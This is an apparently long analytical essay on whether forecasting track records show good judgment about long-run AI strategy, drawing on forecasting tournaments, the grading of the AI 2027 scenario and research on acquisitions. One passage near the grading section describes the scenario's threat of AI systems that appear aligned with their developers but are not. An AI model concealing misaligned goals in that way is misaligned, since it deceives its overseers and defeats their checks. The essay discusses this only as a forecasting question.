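Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009), in *Criteria for performance evaluation*, tested the index on tasks with known answers. They asked 20 students to do mental arithmetic under time pressure and 12 experienced golfers to putt toward a target from different places. People who ranked higher on the index tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.46 for the students and 0.68 for the golfers. This is impressive for a measure that doesn't use the correct sums or the position of the target. But the students were all trying to get the sum right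 and the golfers were all aiming at the same target, so few were likely to be consistently wrong in the way Adviser C might be.

Weiss and colleagues also tested a measure of how close each person came to the group's average answer. It correlated with accuracy even more strongly, at 0.70 and 0.89. They recommend the measure only for tasks that people do reasonably well, and nobody knows whether long-run AI strategy is one of them.

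The index is also hard to use in practice because it requires people to judge the same case more than once under comparable conditions. An adviser may remember her first answer and repeat it. If she instead changes it for a good reason, such as the release of a new model, her score would still fall. The index is therefore better suited to judging routine grant proposals than to deciding whether to support an international treaty.

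### Do the probabilities fit together?

The officer can also check whether an adviser's probabilities are consistent with one another. Suppose an adviser gives a 70 percent chance of a binding AI treaty by 2035. Later, when asked in different words, she gives a 50 percent chance of no such treaty by then. The two figures should add up to 100 percent but add up to 120.

The officer can tell before 2035 that the adviser could have done better. Adding the squared errors of the two answers gives 0.34 if there is a treaty and 0.74 if there isn't. If the adviser had lowered each figure by 10 points, to 60 and 40 percent, the answers would have been consistent and the totals would have been 0.32 and 0.72, which are lower, and therefore better, in both cases.

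Other checks work the same way. An adviser contradicts herself if she thinks a catastrophe is less likely by 2050 than by 2040. Her overall estimate should also follow from its parts. If she gives an 80 percent chance that AI will take over AI research by 2035, a 50 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, and no chance otherwise, her overall estimate of catastrophe should be 40 percent.

But another adviser might put the first chance at 20 percent and the second at 5 percent, which makes 1 percent overall. Both sets of figures are consistent, and at least one is far from the truth. An adviser can also learn the rules and make her numbers consistent before the officer sees them. Consistency checks can therefore expose careless reasoning, but the officer can't use them to decide which of two careful advisers to believe.

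### Are philosophers' intuitions expert?

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about their own judgment. They often test a theory by imagining a case, such as a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone sacrifices one, and asking what seems right. In the early 2000s, researchers began to find that ordinary people's answers varied with irrelevant details, such as the order in which they read the cases. Some philosophers replied that these findings didn't matter, because trained philosophers wouldn't make the same mistakes.

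*Are philosophers expert intuiters?* (Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues, 2010) compared that reply with psychological research on how people become experts and found no good reason to believe that philosophers' training protects them. *On the Role of Intuitions in Experimental Philosophy* (Horvath, 2022) reviewed later experiments and concluded that this kind of expertise is "largely a myth".

Horvath uses chess to show what mastery looks like. He calculates that a typical international master would lose to an average club player in fewer than one game in 100. Philosophy has no such scores, so he asks only whether experts give very different answers from other people. In one study about what a name refers to, 84 percent of philosophers of language and 77 percent of laypeople gave the same answer. A small difference like this doesn't prove that the philosophers lack skill, since both groups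 may find the case easy.

Tests of consistency are more damaging. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order of cases affected ethics specialists' judgments as much as laypeople's, even when the specialists had to stop and reflect or said they already knew the cases. In another study, 29 percent of philosophers gave inconsistent answers to different versions of one thought experiment, although they did somewhat better than laypeople. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes an experiment in which the wording of moral cases swayed both moral philosophers and laypeople. The effect was slightly smaller for the philosophers, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

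The explanation may be a lack of feedback. Horvath says that chess students study thousands of positions and get prompt, reliable corrections from masters or computers, while philosophy students get nothing comparable. He notes that the philosopher Timothy Williamson sees some elements of such practice in philosophical training, but Horvath thinks this training falls far short of what mastery requires. Much of an AI strategist's training is also reading, writing and hearing colleagues' objections, so a strategist's immediate sense that a policy is right deserves similar caution. However, these experiments mostly tested quick verdicts on brief scenarios, and a strategist may do better with weeks to work through a problem.

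Horvath recommends that philosophers always argue for their verdicts, however strong their intuitions, because other people can examine an argument. The officer could ask the same of her advisers. As Goldman warned, she often won't be able to tell whether an argument's premises are true, but she can ask a lawyer about the regulator's powers and an engineer about the safety tests it would require. If the advice also depends on how companies will behave once AI is far more capable, she won't find a specialist who can check that part.

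## Does accuracy on resolved questions carry over to long-run AI questions?

Much of the disagreement over forecasting records would disappear if someone could measure how strongly skill at ordinary forecasting correlates with good judgment about AI decades ahead. Psychologists call the carryover of skill from one task to another "transfer." The stronger the transfer, the more weight the foundation officer should give her advisers' records on the questions she cares about most. But she first has to know how much of a record is luck, because luck doesn't carry over.

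### How many questions separate skill from luck?

Suppose, with invented figures, that one adviser is slightly better than the other, so that over an endless series of questions her Brier score would be 0.02 lower. On a single question, luck easily hides a gap that small. If the difference between the two advisers' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15, their average difference over n independent questions has a standard error (the typical size of the luck left in it) of 0.15/√n. Researchers commonly want a gap of about two standard errors before they take it seriously, which requires

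n = (2 × 0.15 / 0.02)² = 225 questions.

After only 25 questions, the standard error is 0.03, and the worse adviser will be ahead about a quarter of the time.

The Good Judgment Project came close to that number, with 199 events in two years, but an AI strategist may have only a few dozen resolved questions about AI. The answers to those questions also tend to move together. If companies find a better way to train models, scores rise in mathematics, coding and reading at once, and an adviser who expected slow progress is wrong about all three for the same reason. When the results on any two questions have a correlation of ρ, n questions carry only as much information as

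n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, 40 AI questions are worth about 4.5 independent questions. The standard error is then about 0.07, more than three times the gap, and the better adviser will be ahead only about 61 percent of the time. Adding questions of the same kind barely helps, because even a thousand of them would be worth fewer than five.

Forecasters' track records are also weaker on AI questions than on other subjects. Metaculus, a website that combines the predictions of many volunteers, ran a tournament on AI progress in 2019. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies AI scenarios, cites one review that found Metaculus "narrowly beats chance" in that tournament and did worse than usual on questions with numerical answers. Mühlbacher and Scoblic reached a more favorable verdict on a different set of AI questions, though they too thought AI questions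 tend to be harder than most.

Forecasting skill may still transfer to AI despite these results, because everyone can do worse on a harder subject while the same people remain the most accurate. To measure transfer, researchers would have to check whether the people who forecast best on other subjects also forecast best on AI.

### One spectacular success

Denrell and Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, argue that foreseeing something almost everyone else missed can be a sign of poor judgment. Extreme events are rare, so forecasters who consider all the available information seldom predict them. Those who rely on intuition predict them more often and are sometimes right. The people who foresee an extreme event are therefore likely to be those who trust their intuition, and they tend to be less accurate over a wide range of forecasts. An officer who can't wait for hundreds of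 questions to resolve might look for an adviser with one such success, and could end up choosing someone with poor judgment.

In an invented example, a group has 80 careful forecasters and 20 reckless ones. When a boom is coming, 5 percent of the careful forecasters predict it, and they almost never predict one otherwise. Each year, half of the reckless forecasters predict a boom, whatever the evidence. When a boom arrives, four careful forecasters and ten reckless ones will have predicted it. A forecaster who predicted it therefore has a 71 percent chance of being reckless, compared with 20 percent for a forecaster picked at random from the whole group.

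Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments and in The Wall Street Journal's surveys of economic forecasters. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, described the forecaster who correctly predicted the most unusual outcomes for interest rates and inflation. He got six right but had the worst record overall, missing by 41.5 percent on average while the others missed by 17.4 percent. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation after visiting a California clothing company that couldn't make its $250 jeans fast enough. In the two previous periods he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. According to NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, Fang worries that "forecaster of the year" awards may go to "a procession of cranks".

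Incentives are another possible explanation, besides poor judgment. Mitchell and Pearce also studied The Wall Street Journal's panel, and their results fit the idea that independent forecasters make more radical predictions than those who work for financial institutions. A forecaster trying to build a reputation may gain more from one famous success than from years of being roughly right. Denrell chose the surveys because he thought these forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic, but they may still have had reasons to stand out. An adviser who exaggerates in public could be more careful in private, although the officer would have no record of the private advice.

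The argument also depends on extreme events being rare. In AI, outcomes that most forecasters considered unlikely have happened several times in a few years, so someone who kept expecting them may have understood something others missed. To tell that person from a reckless forecaster, the officer needs to count false alarms as well as successes.

### How much a good record should raise expectations

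Once the officer has a long record, she can estimate what it implies about strategy. If forecasting scores and strategic skill both follow bell curves, then

expected strategic skill = z × √reliability × transfer correlation.

Here z is how far the adviser's forecasting score is above the average, in standard deviations. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between people rather than luck. Its square root is the correlation between a person's score and their true forecasting skill. The transfer correlation is the correlation between true forecasting skill and strategic skill. The result is in standard deviations above the average strategist.

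An adviser who just reaches the top 2 percent has a z-score of 2.05. Suppose the reliability is 0.64, so its square root is 0.8.

| Transfer correlation | Expected strategic skill | Chance of being above average | Chance of being in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Average | 50% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.49 above average | 69% | 21% |
| 0.7 | 1.15 above average | 92% | 44% |

With a correlation of 0.3, the forecasting record is a modest advantage, perhaps enough to decide between two advisers who seem otherwise equal. With a correlation of 0.7, few reasons for choosing one over the other would be better. Even then, an adviser in the top 2% of forecasters would more likely than not be outside the top 10% of strategists.

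Nobody knows how strongly accuracy on resolved questions correlates with strategic skill, because there is no agreed way to measure strategic skill. The superforecasters' good results on laboratory tests suggest that they reason well in general, but no laboratory test measures how well they can judge which AI policy will turn out best in 2050. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, treats the use of track records for long-range questions as an open problem. It proposes scoring forecasters on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away and looking for early indicators that predict later developments.

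Switching to a record of only AI questions may not help much. Skill at AI questions probably has more in common with AI strategy than skill at predicting elections does, so suppose the correlation rises to 0.7. But if the record covers a few dozen questions whose outcomes tend to be linked, its reliability might be only 0.1. The expected skill is then 2.05 × 0.32 × 0.7, or 0.45, slightly less than for the long general record with a correlation of 0.3. The officer may have to choose between a more reliable record and a more relevant one.

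### The 2022 tournament, three years later

The best direct evidence comes from the tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters gave very different estimates of the risk of extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 participants, partly to learn whether people who are accurate in the short run have a particular view of the long run. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers, on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy.

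The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse than either the superforecasters or the experts, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

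Both groups also underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probabilities they had given to the results AI later achieved on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
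| Score on QuALITY (reading long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts look much better here, but the same advances in language models drove all four outcomes. If the outcomes count as a single surprise, they favor the experts by only about 2 to 1 or 4 to 1. An officer who treated them as independent and multiplied the ratios between the two columns would get about 65 to 1.

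The experts lost this advantage on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. The median expert forecast that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median superforecaster said $4.50. It cost $7.50. Experts also expected machines to capture 0.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. A general belief that technology moves fast would have helped a forecaster on AI and hurt them on climate, so the officer can learn little about who understands AI from an overall score that mixes the two.

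Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to extend the current trend. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than picking individual forecasters did. The median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical participant's. It may have slightly outperformed the no-change rule, but it didn't outperform trend extrapolation.

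### What a correlation near zero can show

The institute divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The institute concluded that short-run accuracy has so far provided limited evidence about whose long-run estimates to believe.

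In this tournament, superforecasters weren't more accurate than AI experts on the questions that have resolved, and the most accurate individuals didn't lean toward either high or low risk. This weakens a common use of forecasting records, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's suggestion that anyone who takes extinction estimates seriously should prefer superforecasters' estimates to AI experts'. An officer can't use these results to claim that good forecasters think AI is safe, or that they think it's dangerous.

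The institute measured whether accurate short-run forecasters gave higher or lower long-run estimates, not whether their accuracy transferred, which would mean that their long-run estimates were also closer to the truth. Suppose a well-informed estimate of some risk would be 5 percent. The good forecasters might all say about 5 percent, while the poor ones divide evenly between far lower and far higher estimates. Accuracy would then have no correlation with higher or lower estimates, even though it transferred very well. A sign of this would be closer agreement among the good forecasters than among the poor ones.

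Luck in the short-run scores could also hide a real correlation. If luck makes up three-quarters of the variation in those scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and belief would appear as only 0.15. With 169 people, the standard error is about 0.08, so researchers would have roughly an even chance of missing it. The results are therefore better evidence against a very strong link than against a weak one.

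The risk estimates are also noisy. In a survey discussed in the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when they answered in odds (such as "1 in 1,000") instead of percentages. An institute employee, giving a personal view, expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, since most experts had already thought about the subject and superforecasters are used to probabilities. Another commenter pointed out that even a much smaller effect could change an estimate a thousandfold. If a person's estimate depends that much on the wording of the question, no measure of skill will correlate strongly with it.

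The participants weren't typical of their professions either. About 42 percent of the experts and 9 percent of the superforecasters said they had attended a meetup of effective altruists, many of whom worry about extinction. According to one commenter, 51 percent of the experts dropped out, compared with 19 percent of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in dramatic possibilities, so the tournament can't show how AI experts in general would have done.

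Other ways of identifying good forecasters lead to conflicting conclusions. Participants who were best at predicting one another's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. That could reflect good judgment, or it could mean that people with typical views find it easier to guess what others think. A different commenter looked at forecasters who had excelled in the writer Scott Alexander's annual contest and noticed that several gave AI catastrophe a higher chance than the average superforecaster did. The commenter admitted that there were only a few of them and that they might have stood out because they shared the commenter's views. An officer could therefore find a group of accurate forecasters to support either position.

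More evidence will arrive in 2030, when the next large set of questions comes due. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. The institute plans to compare accuracy on questions due in 2024, 2030 and 2050. This would directly test whether the same people stay accurate as the horizon grows, but the officer will have made most of her grants by the time the last results are in.

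### Why a surprising result may not separate two worldviews

Superforecasters gave the Olympiad result about one chance in 43 and experts about one in 12, and it happened. An officer who had considered the two groups equally reliable on this question should now favor the experts by about 79 to 21.

She should change her mind much less about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. People can expect rapid progress in mathematics for many reasons that don't imply people will lose control of AI, for instance because computers can check many of the answers and companies can train their models on them. Suppose one adviser thinks catastrophe is likely and gave Olympiad gold a 10 percent chance, while another thinks it very unlikely and gave gold 8 percent. The medal badly surprised both advisers by almost the same amount, so it favors the first by only 1.25 to 1, which would move an undecided officer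 from 50 to about 56 percent.

The *AI 2027* and AI as Normal Technology teams had the same difficulty because their near-term predictions were so similar. In another project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people. Some of them put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and others put it at 0.12 percent. The institute asked them to look for questions that would resolve by 2030 and do more to change their minds.

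A larger survey had the same problem. At the start of 2025, 421 people, mostly readers of the AI Digest newsletter and its posts on X, predicted how AI would develop that year. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares this half with those who expected such machines later. The group with shorter timelines tended to predict higher benchmark scores, but overall the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with longer timelines did slightly better, by a margin that could easily have been chance.

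Epoch AI gives one reason why forecasting accuracy might not distinguish people who expect human-level AI soon from people who expect it to take decades. Some people expect it to take decades because they think benchmarks will improve slowly. Others expect benchmarks to improve quickly but think high scores are weak evidence that AI can do real jobs. People with this second view can predict next year's benchmark scores as well as those who think human-level AI is close.

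Accuracy in the survey also varied widely across AI questions. The median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the best result was 40.7 percent. On Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills, the median forecast was 62 percent and the result was 82 percent. The median forecast for the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Respondents expected 2 percent of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, about three times the true share. Epoch AI thinks they did worse on real-world effects partly because there was less good data to extrapolate. Long-run strategy depends heavily on such effects, and even less data is available for forecasting them that far ahead.

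### Daniel Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Some people have long public records on AI, and Daniel Kokotajlo's is among the most impressive. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, *AI 2027*'s lead author wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario in which he tried to describe each year from 2022 to 2026 as realistically as he could. Scott Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", though he also listed several things Kokotajlo had got wrong.

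*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) checks the scenario more systematically. It rates 19 of 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 as completely correct, nine as partly correct or ambiguous, and seven as wrong. Seven of the nine predictions for 2022 were completely correct, compared with five of ten for 2023 and seven of 16 for 2024. The samples are small, but they suggest that accuracy fell as the predictions reached further ahead.

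Kokotajlo reviewed his successes and failures in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He had foreseen that companies would get better answers by letting models work for longer, and that copies of a model would work together and check one another's output. He had also expected AI assistants to arrive in 2026. He said he had reasoned from the technology of the time to the obvious next step, and then to the step after that. He thought he had been somewhat lucky to get the exact years right.

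His largest mistake was expecting AI to produce so much propaganda, and to censor so effectively, that political groups would end up using separate internet services. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024 and overestimated how fast companies would build new chip factories. He correctly predicted that companies would create AI agents, but he expected them to do it by training language models on games such as Diplomacy, and they mostly used mathematics, coding and web research.

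This record is stronger evidence than the single successes that Denrell and Fang studied, because it contains dozens of claims and someone has counted the failures. But Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for most of the claims, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. Many of the claims also depended on one correct idea, that language models would keep improving and become useful products. If the 35 results had a correlation of 0.2, they would be equivalent to about 4.5 independent predictions. People also paid attention to this scenario because its predictions turned out well. To learn how unusual it was, someone would have to find and grade the other detailed scenarios from 2021.

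The mistakes suggest that he may be better at predicting AI technology than at predicting how societies respond to it, which would be another case of fractionated expertise. He rejects the broader criticism that people like him always overestimate how fast AI will spread. He had expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots by 2026, and he says the real number is in the billions. He had also predicted that AI would not raise economic growth in 2026. He thinks that, if anything, he slightly underestimated AI's spread.

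When Collier asked how much his success should make her trust *AI 2027*, he answered, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." The newer scenario extends fewer years ahead, which should make prediction easier, but it contains more technological changes, including an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. His 2021 predictions covered the step from models that predict text to agents that act. An intelligence explosion would be a different kind of event, and he has no track record of predicting events of that kind.

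### Grading "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo's organization, the AI Futures Project, has also begun to check the newer scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that AI progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace and that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. At that pace, the scenario's "takeoff", the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of within 2027. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the organization moved the takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

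The individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from 72 percent to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October, not in June as predicted.

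The overall figure depends on how the graders combine such results. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions were about computing power, so the graders first averaged within each subject to keep that one from dominating. This gave a pace of between 58 and 66 percent. Counting all 15 predictions separately would have given a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. The graders' choice made their own forecasts look worse, but an officer who saw only the number 65 wouldn't know how much it could change with a different averaging method.

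It was also hard to determine what the scenario had predicted. Its authors had published a graph of the length of coding tasks AI could complete, and the graph contained an error. Actual progress was 66 percent as fast as the faulty graph showed, but 104 percent as fast as a central version of the underlying model predicted. They had also overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025. After they lowered that estimate, the level AI had reached by the end of the year looked like almost no progress against the original forecast. The AI Futures Project later said this arguably made the grade unfairly harsh.

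A pace of 65 percent also has a clear meaning only if AI is following the scenario's path. Someone who doubts that an intelligence explosion will ever happen could accept every grade for 2025, since rising revenue and better coding tools also fit their view. The AI Futures Project itself doubts that even the evidence from 2026 will make anyone highly confident about whether a takeoff will begin in 2027. Its forecasts moved later during 2025, then slightly earlier in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These revisions show that its members respond to evidence, but not whether they are right about what happens after AI can do its own research.

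The predictions that matter most to the officer are the hardest to grade. In *AI 2027*, the danger comes from AI systems that appear to share their developers' goals but don't. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* noted that benchmark scores and revenue can be checked precisely, but there is no comparable measure of whether a model is aligned until something goes wrong. The scenario's 2025 grades therefore measure how well its authors predict the speed of AI progress. To decide whether to fund alignment research, the officer also needs to know how likely AI systems are to turn against people.

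## Does predicting well mean choosing well?

Even if skill at ordinary forecasting carried over fully to long-run AI questions, the foundation officer would know only which adviser predicts better. She would still have to decide what to fund, and two advisers who expect the same future can give her opposite advice.

### What a choice needs besides a forecast

Before anyone can choose well, someone has to find the options. In a forecasting tournament, the organizers write the questions and the forecasters only answer them. The officer's advisers have proposed technical safety research and a new regulator, but the best use of her money might be something neither has thought of, such as an office that collects reports of AI accidents. She wouldn't discover that option even if she had perfect forecasts about the other two.

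She also needs to know what difference each option would make. If AI companies are going to publish more safety tests anyway, she gains little by funding a group that campaigns for this, however accurately the group's supporters predicted the change. In *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts*, Muehlhauser (2016) wrote that Open Philanthropy's grant decisions rely on judgments about what will happen if it makes a grant and what will happen if it doesn't.

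Then she has to weigh the results against each other. Suppose both advisers expect a regulator to lower the chance of a serious accident from 10 percent to 8 percent and to delay some useful medical products by a year. They could still disagree about whether to create the regulator, because one of them minds the delay more.

Finally, she has to decide when to act. Suppose a legislature is considering an AI safety bill and the officer can pay experts to help draft it. Only one of two possible designs would work, and today she has an even chance of picking it. If she waits a year, she will know which one works, but the legislators may have lost interest. She should wait only if the chance that they will still be interested is above 50 percent.

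### The outcome nobody sees

Suppose the officer must choose between two actions, a and b, and the result will be either good or bad. Write P(good | a) for the probability of a good result if she does a, and V for how much she values a result. The expected value of a is

P(good | a) × V(good) + [1 − P(good | a)] × V(bad).

Subtracting the same expression for b leaves

[P(good | a) − P(good | b)] × [V(good) − V(bad)].

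The second bracket is positive because she prefers good results to bad ones. She should therefore choose a if P(good | a) − P(good | b) is positive, and b if it is negative. When there are more than two possible results, which action is better can also depend on her values.

If she does a, she sees how a turned out but never sees what b would have led to, so the result doesn't show whether she chose well. Suppose a had a 60 percent chance of success and b had 80 percent. Then a was the wrong choice, even though it would usually succeed. The right choice can also be one that usually fails, as when a had a 30 percent chance and b had 10 percent.

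Forecasters face the same limit when someone scores them. In another invented case, two advisers are asked about a proposed AI law. One thinks it will make companies more careful, while the other thinks it will drive the most dangerous work to countries with weaker rules.

| | First adviser | Second adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of a serious accident if it passes | 10% | 10% |
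| Chance of a serious accident if it fails | 20% | 5% |
| Effect of the law on the risk | Halves it | Doubles it |
| Brier score on the law if it passes | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The law passes, and both advisers get the same excellent score. They will also get the same score on whether an accident follows, because they gave the same probability of an accident if the law passed. They disagree only about what would have happened if the law had failed, which no one can now observe. A thousand more questions of this kind wouldn't show any difference between them, even though one would have told the officer to support the law and the other to fight it.

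If the law had not passed, the officer would have had some evidence about which adviser's estimate was better. An accident would have favored the first adviser's estimate by 4 to 1, and no accident would have favored the second's by about 1.2 to 1. She could also compare countries that have such a law with countries that don't, but they probably differ in other ways that affect the risk. Both sides of the debate over chip controls were likewise able to claim DeepSeek's success as support for their view, because no one could observe what would have happened without the controls.

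### What executives learn from buying companies

Few people make strategic choices about AI often enough for researchers to study their results statistically. Company acquisitions are a useful substitute because they are also large, infrequent and complicated. Researchers can at least track the buyer's share price afterward.

Haleblian and Finkelstein (1999), in *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance*, studied 449 acquisitions. *The impact of organisational and managerial acquisition experience on MA performance* (2014) dates these to between 1980 and 1992. They found a U-shaped relationship between experience and performance, in which companies that had made no acquisitions before, or many, did better than those that had made some. Companies also did better when the business they bought resembled those they had bought earlier.

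Haleblian and Finkelstein's explanation is that companies with a little experience apply its lessons to deals that only look similar, while companies with more experience learn to tell which lessons fit. One of their examples is Philip Morris, which bought the Miller Brewing Company in 1969 and made it a success. About a decade later it bought the soft drink maker 7-Up, thought the business was reasonably similar to beer, and used the same methods. Philip Morris lost $25 million and sold 7-Up. In Hogarth's terms, the learning setting (beer) didn't match the target setting (soft drinks).

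The U-shape has other possible explanations. For example, companies whose early acquisitions go badly may stop buying, so the very experienced buyers may be those who were good at it from the start. The relationship was also weak. A later review lists the study's overall correlation between experience and performance as −0.14, so a straight-line relationship would account for only about 2 percent of the variation in performance.

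The management scholar Maurizio Zollo examined whether executives know how well their past deals went. For *Superstitious Learning Revisited* (2005), an early version of his 2009 paper *Superstitious Learning with Rare Strategic Decisions*, he surveyed the 250 largest American bank holding companies and got usable data on 167 acquisitions that 29 of them made between 1986 and 1995. Managers rated each of their bank's acquisitions on a five-point scale from "many problems" to "great". Zollo compared the ratings with the bank's stock returns over the 36 months after each deal, relative to companies of similar size and valuation.

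The correlation between the managers' ratings and the returns was 0.063, too small to distinguish from zero. Banks also did worse on their next deal when their managers believed that more of their earlier deals had succeeded. Banks one standard deviation higher on this measure had returns about 21 percentage points lower over the three years, after Zollo allowed for differences such as the size of the two banks and the quality of the one being bought.

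Zollo recognized that this alone could be a return to average after a lucky streak. He therefore checked whether the pattern grew stronger with experience, which he thought would be better evidence that confidence was growing faster than competence. The pattern did grow stronger. At an average level of experience, the same difference in perceived success went with returns about 14 points lower, and for banks with roughly ten more acquisitions, about 32 points lower. Experience by itself had no clear effect, so the harm seemed to come from combining a lot of experience with a high opinion of the results.

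Banks that had written down what they knew in many manuals, checklists and staffing models avoided the problem entirely. It was also less severe for banks that had bought a mixture of strong and weak targets.

These results come from 29 banks during a decade of unusually heavy merging. When a bank bought several others within three years, those deals were measured over overlapping stretches of the same share price, so the 167 deals are not all independent. The managers gave their ratings in 1996, after most of the results were in, and their memories may have changed. A bank's share price also depends on much besides one acquisition, so the returns may be a poor measure of how a deal went, which could partly explain why the ratings don't match them. In that case, though, the executives also lacked a reliable measure of how their deals went.

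The larger body of research is more favorable to experience. Langosch and Tumlinson, in *Does Experience Improve Acquisition Performance?*, combined 89 studies, including both of these, covering 83,132 deals. The average correlation between experience and performance was 0.03 (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.05). They found no type of deal for which experience reliably made results worse, and they doubt that executives across a population of companies could keep learning the wrong lesson from experience.

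So the claim that experience generally harms acquirers doesn't hold up, but the benefit of experience is tiny. A buyer one standard deviation more experienced than average would have about a 51 percent chance of doing better than average. An officer choosing between advisers could almost ignore an advantage that small.

Langosch and Tumlinson found a larger correlation, 0.14, in 15 studies of deals that crossed both national borders and industries and that judged success by company accounts or similar internal information. They suggest that experience helps most when deals are complex, which would be encouraging for AI strategists. But some of the studies that used internal information relied on managers' own assessments of the deals. Across all the deals, experience had a correlation of 0.13 with success as managers rated it but only 0.03 with accounting ratios such as return on assets.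 Managers may see benefits that don't appear in the accounts, but the same difference would arise if experienced managers became too generous in rating their own results, as Zollo's findings suggest.

None of this research measured how well the executives could forecast, so it can't show whether good forecasters make better acquisitions. It does show that people can make a rare strategic choice ten or twenty times, with money at stake and a share price to watch, and still not know how well they have done. An AI strategist who says her past advice worked usually has less evidence than the executives had about their acquisitions.

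### Open Philanthropy's predictions about its own grants

Open Philanthropy came closer to testing forecasting and choosing together, because the people who recommended its grants also made predictions about them. For example, a staff member investigating a grant could predict a 70 percent chance that the recipient would reach a certain milestone within a year. Prieto (2022) reported the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*

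By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions. Of these, 1,345 were ready to score, and staff had marked 743 as true or false. About half of the 743 had come true. The staff's Brier score was 0.217, compared with 0.250 for answering 50 percent every time. Untrained volunteers in the first year of the Good Judgment Project scored 0.21, although they were answering different questions.

A Brier score can be split into parts that show where it came from:

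Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error.

Uncertainty is 0.250 here because the events were about evenly divided between those that happened and those that didn't. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate the two groups, and Prieto put it at 0.037 out of a possible 0.250. That leaves a calibration error of about 0.004. The staff were well calibrated but not very good at telling which predictions would come true. Prieto notes that they made most of their forecasts in seconds or minutes and had many other duties.

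The main exception to the staff's good calibration was in their most confident predictions. Events they gave more than a 90 percent chance happened only slightly more than half the time. That would be a serious fault in an adviser, but there were only eight such predictions. Longer-range forecasts were about as accurate as shorter ones, possibly because staff avoided distant questions that seemed too hard. Only 13 percent of the predictions were for four or more years ahead.

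The score might also make the staff look better at predicting than they are, since the person who made a prediction usually decided later whether it had come true. Prieto warns that people may pick events that are easy to predict or settle ambiguous cases in their own favor without noticing.

Prieto's examples mostly concern what grant recipients would do, such as whether an organization would have staff in two more European countries by 2018 or hire analysts within three months. Others concern opinions, such as whether Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant or whether a trusted expert would consider the work very good. The example closest to ultimate impact was a forecast that a group would help secure more than 20 pledges from companies to stop using eggs from caged hens, which would improve the lives of over 20 million hens if the companies kept their word.

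Even a forecast about the hens' welfare would not have shown whether the grant improved it. Open Philanthropy recorded predictions for scoring only after it had approved a grant, so the scores cover predictions about what would happen with the money, not what would have happened without it. If an organization would have opened its European offices anyway, the prediction still comes true, and the investigator gets a good score even though the grant made no difference.

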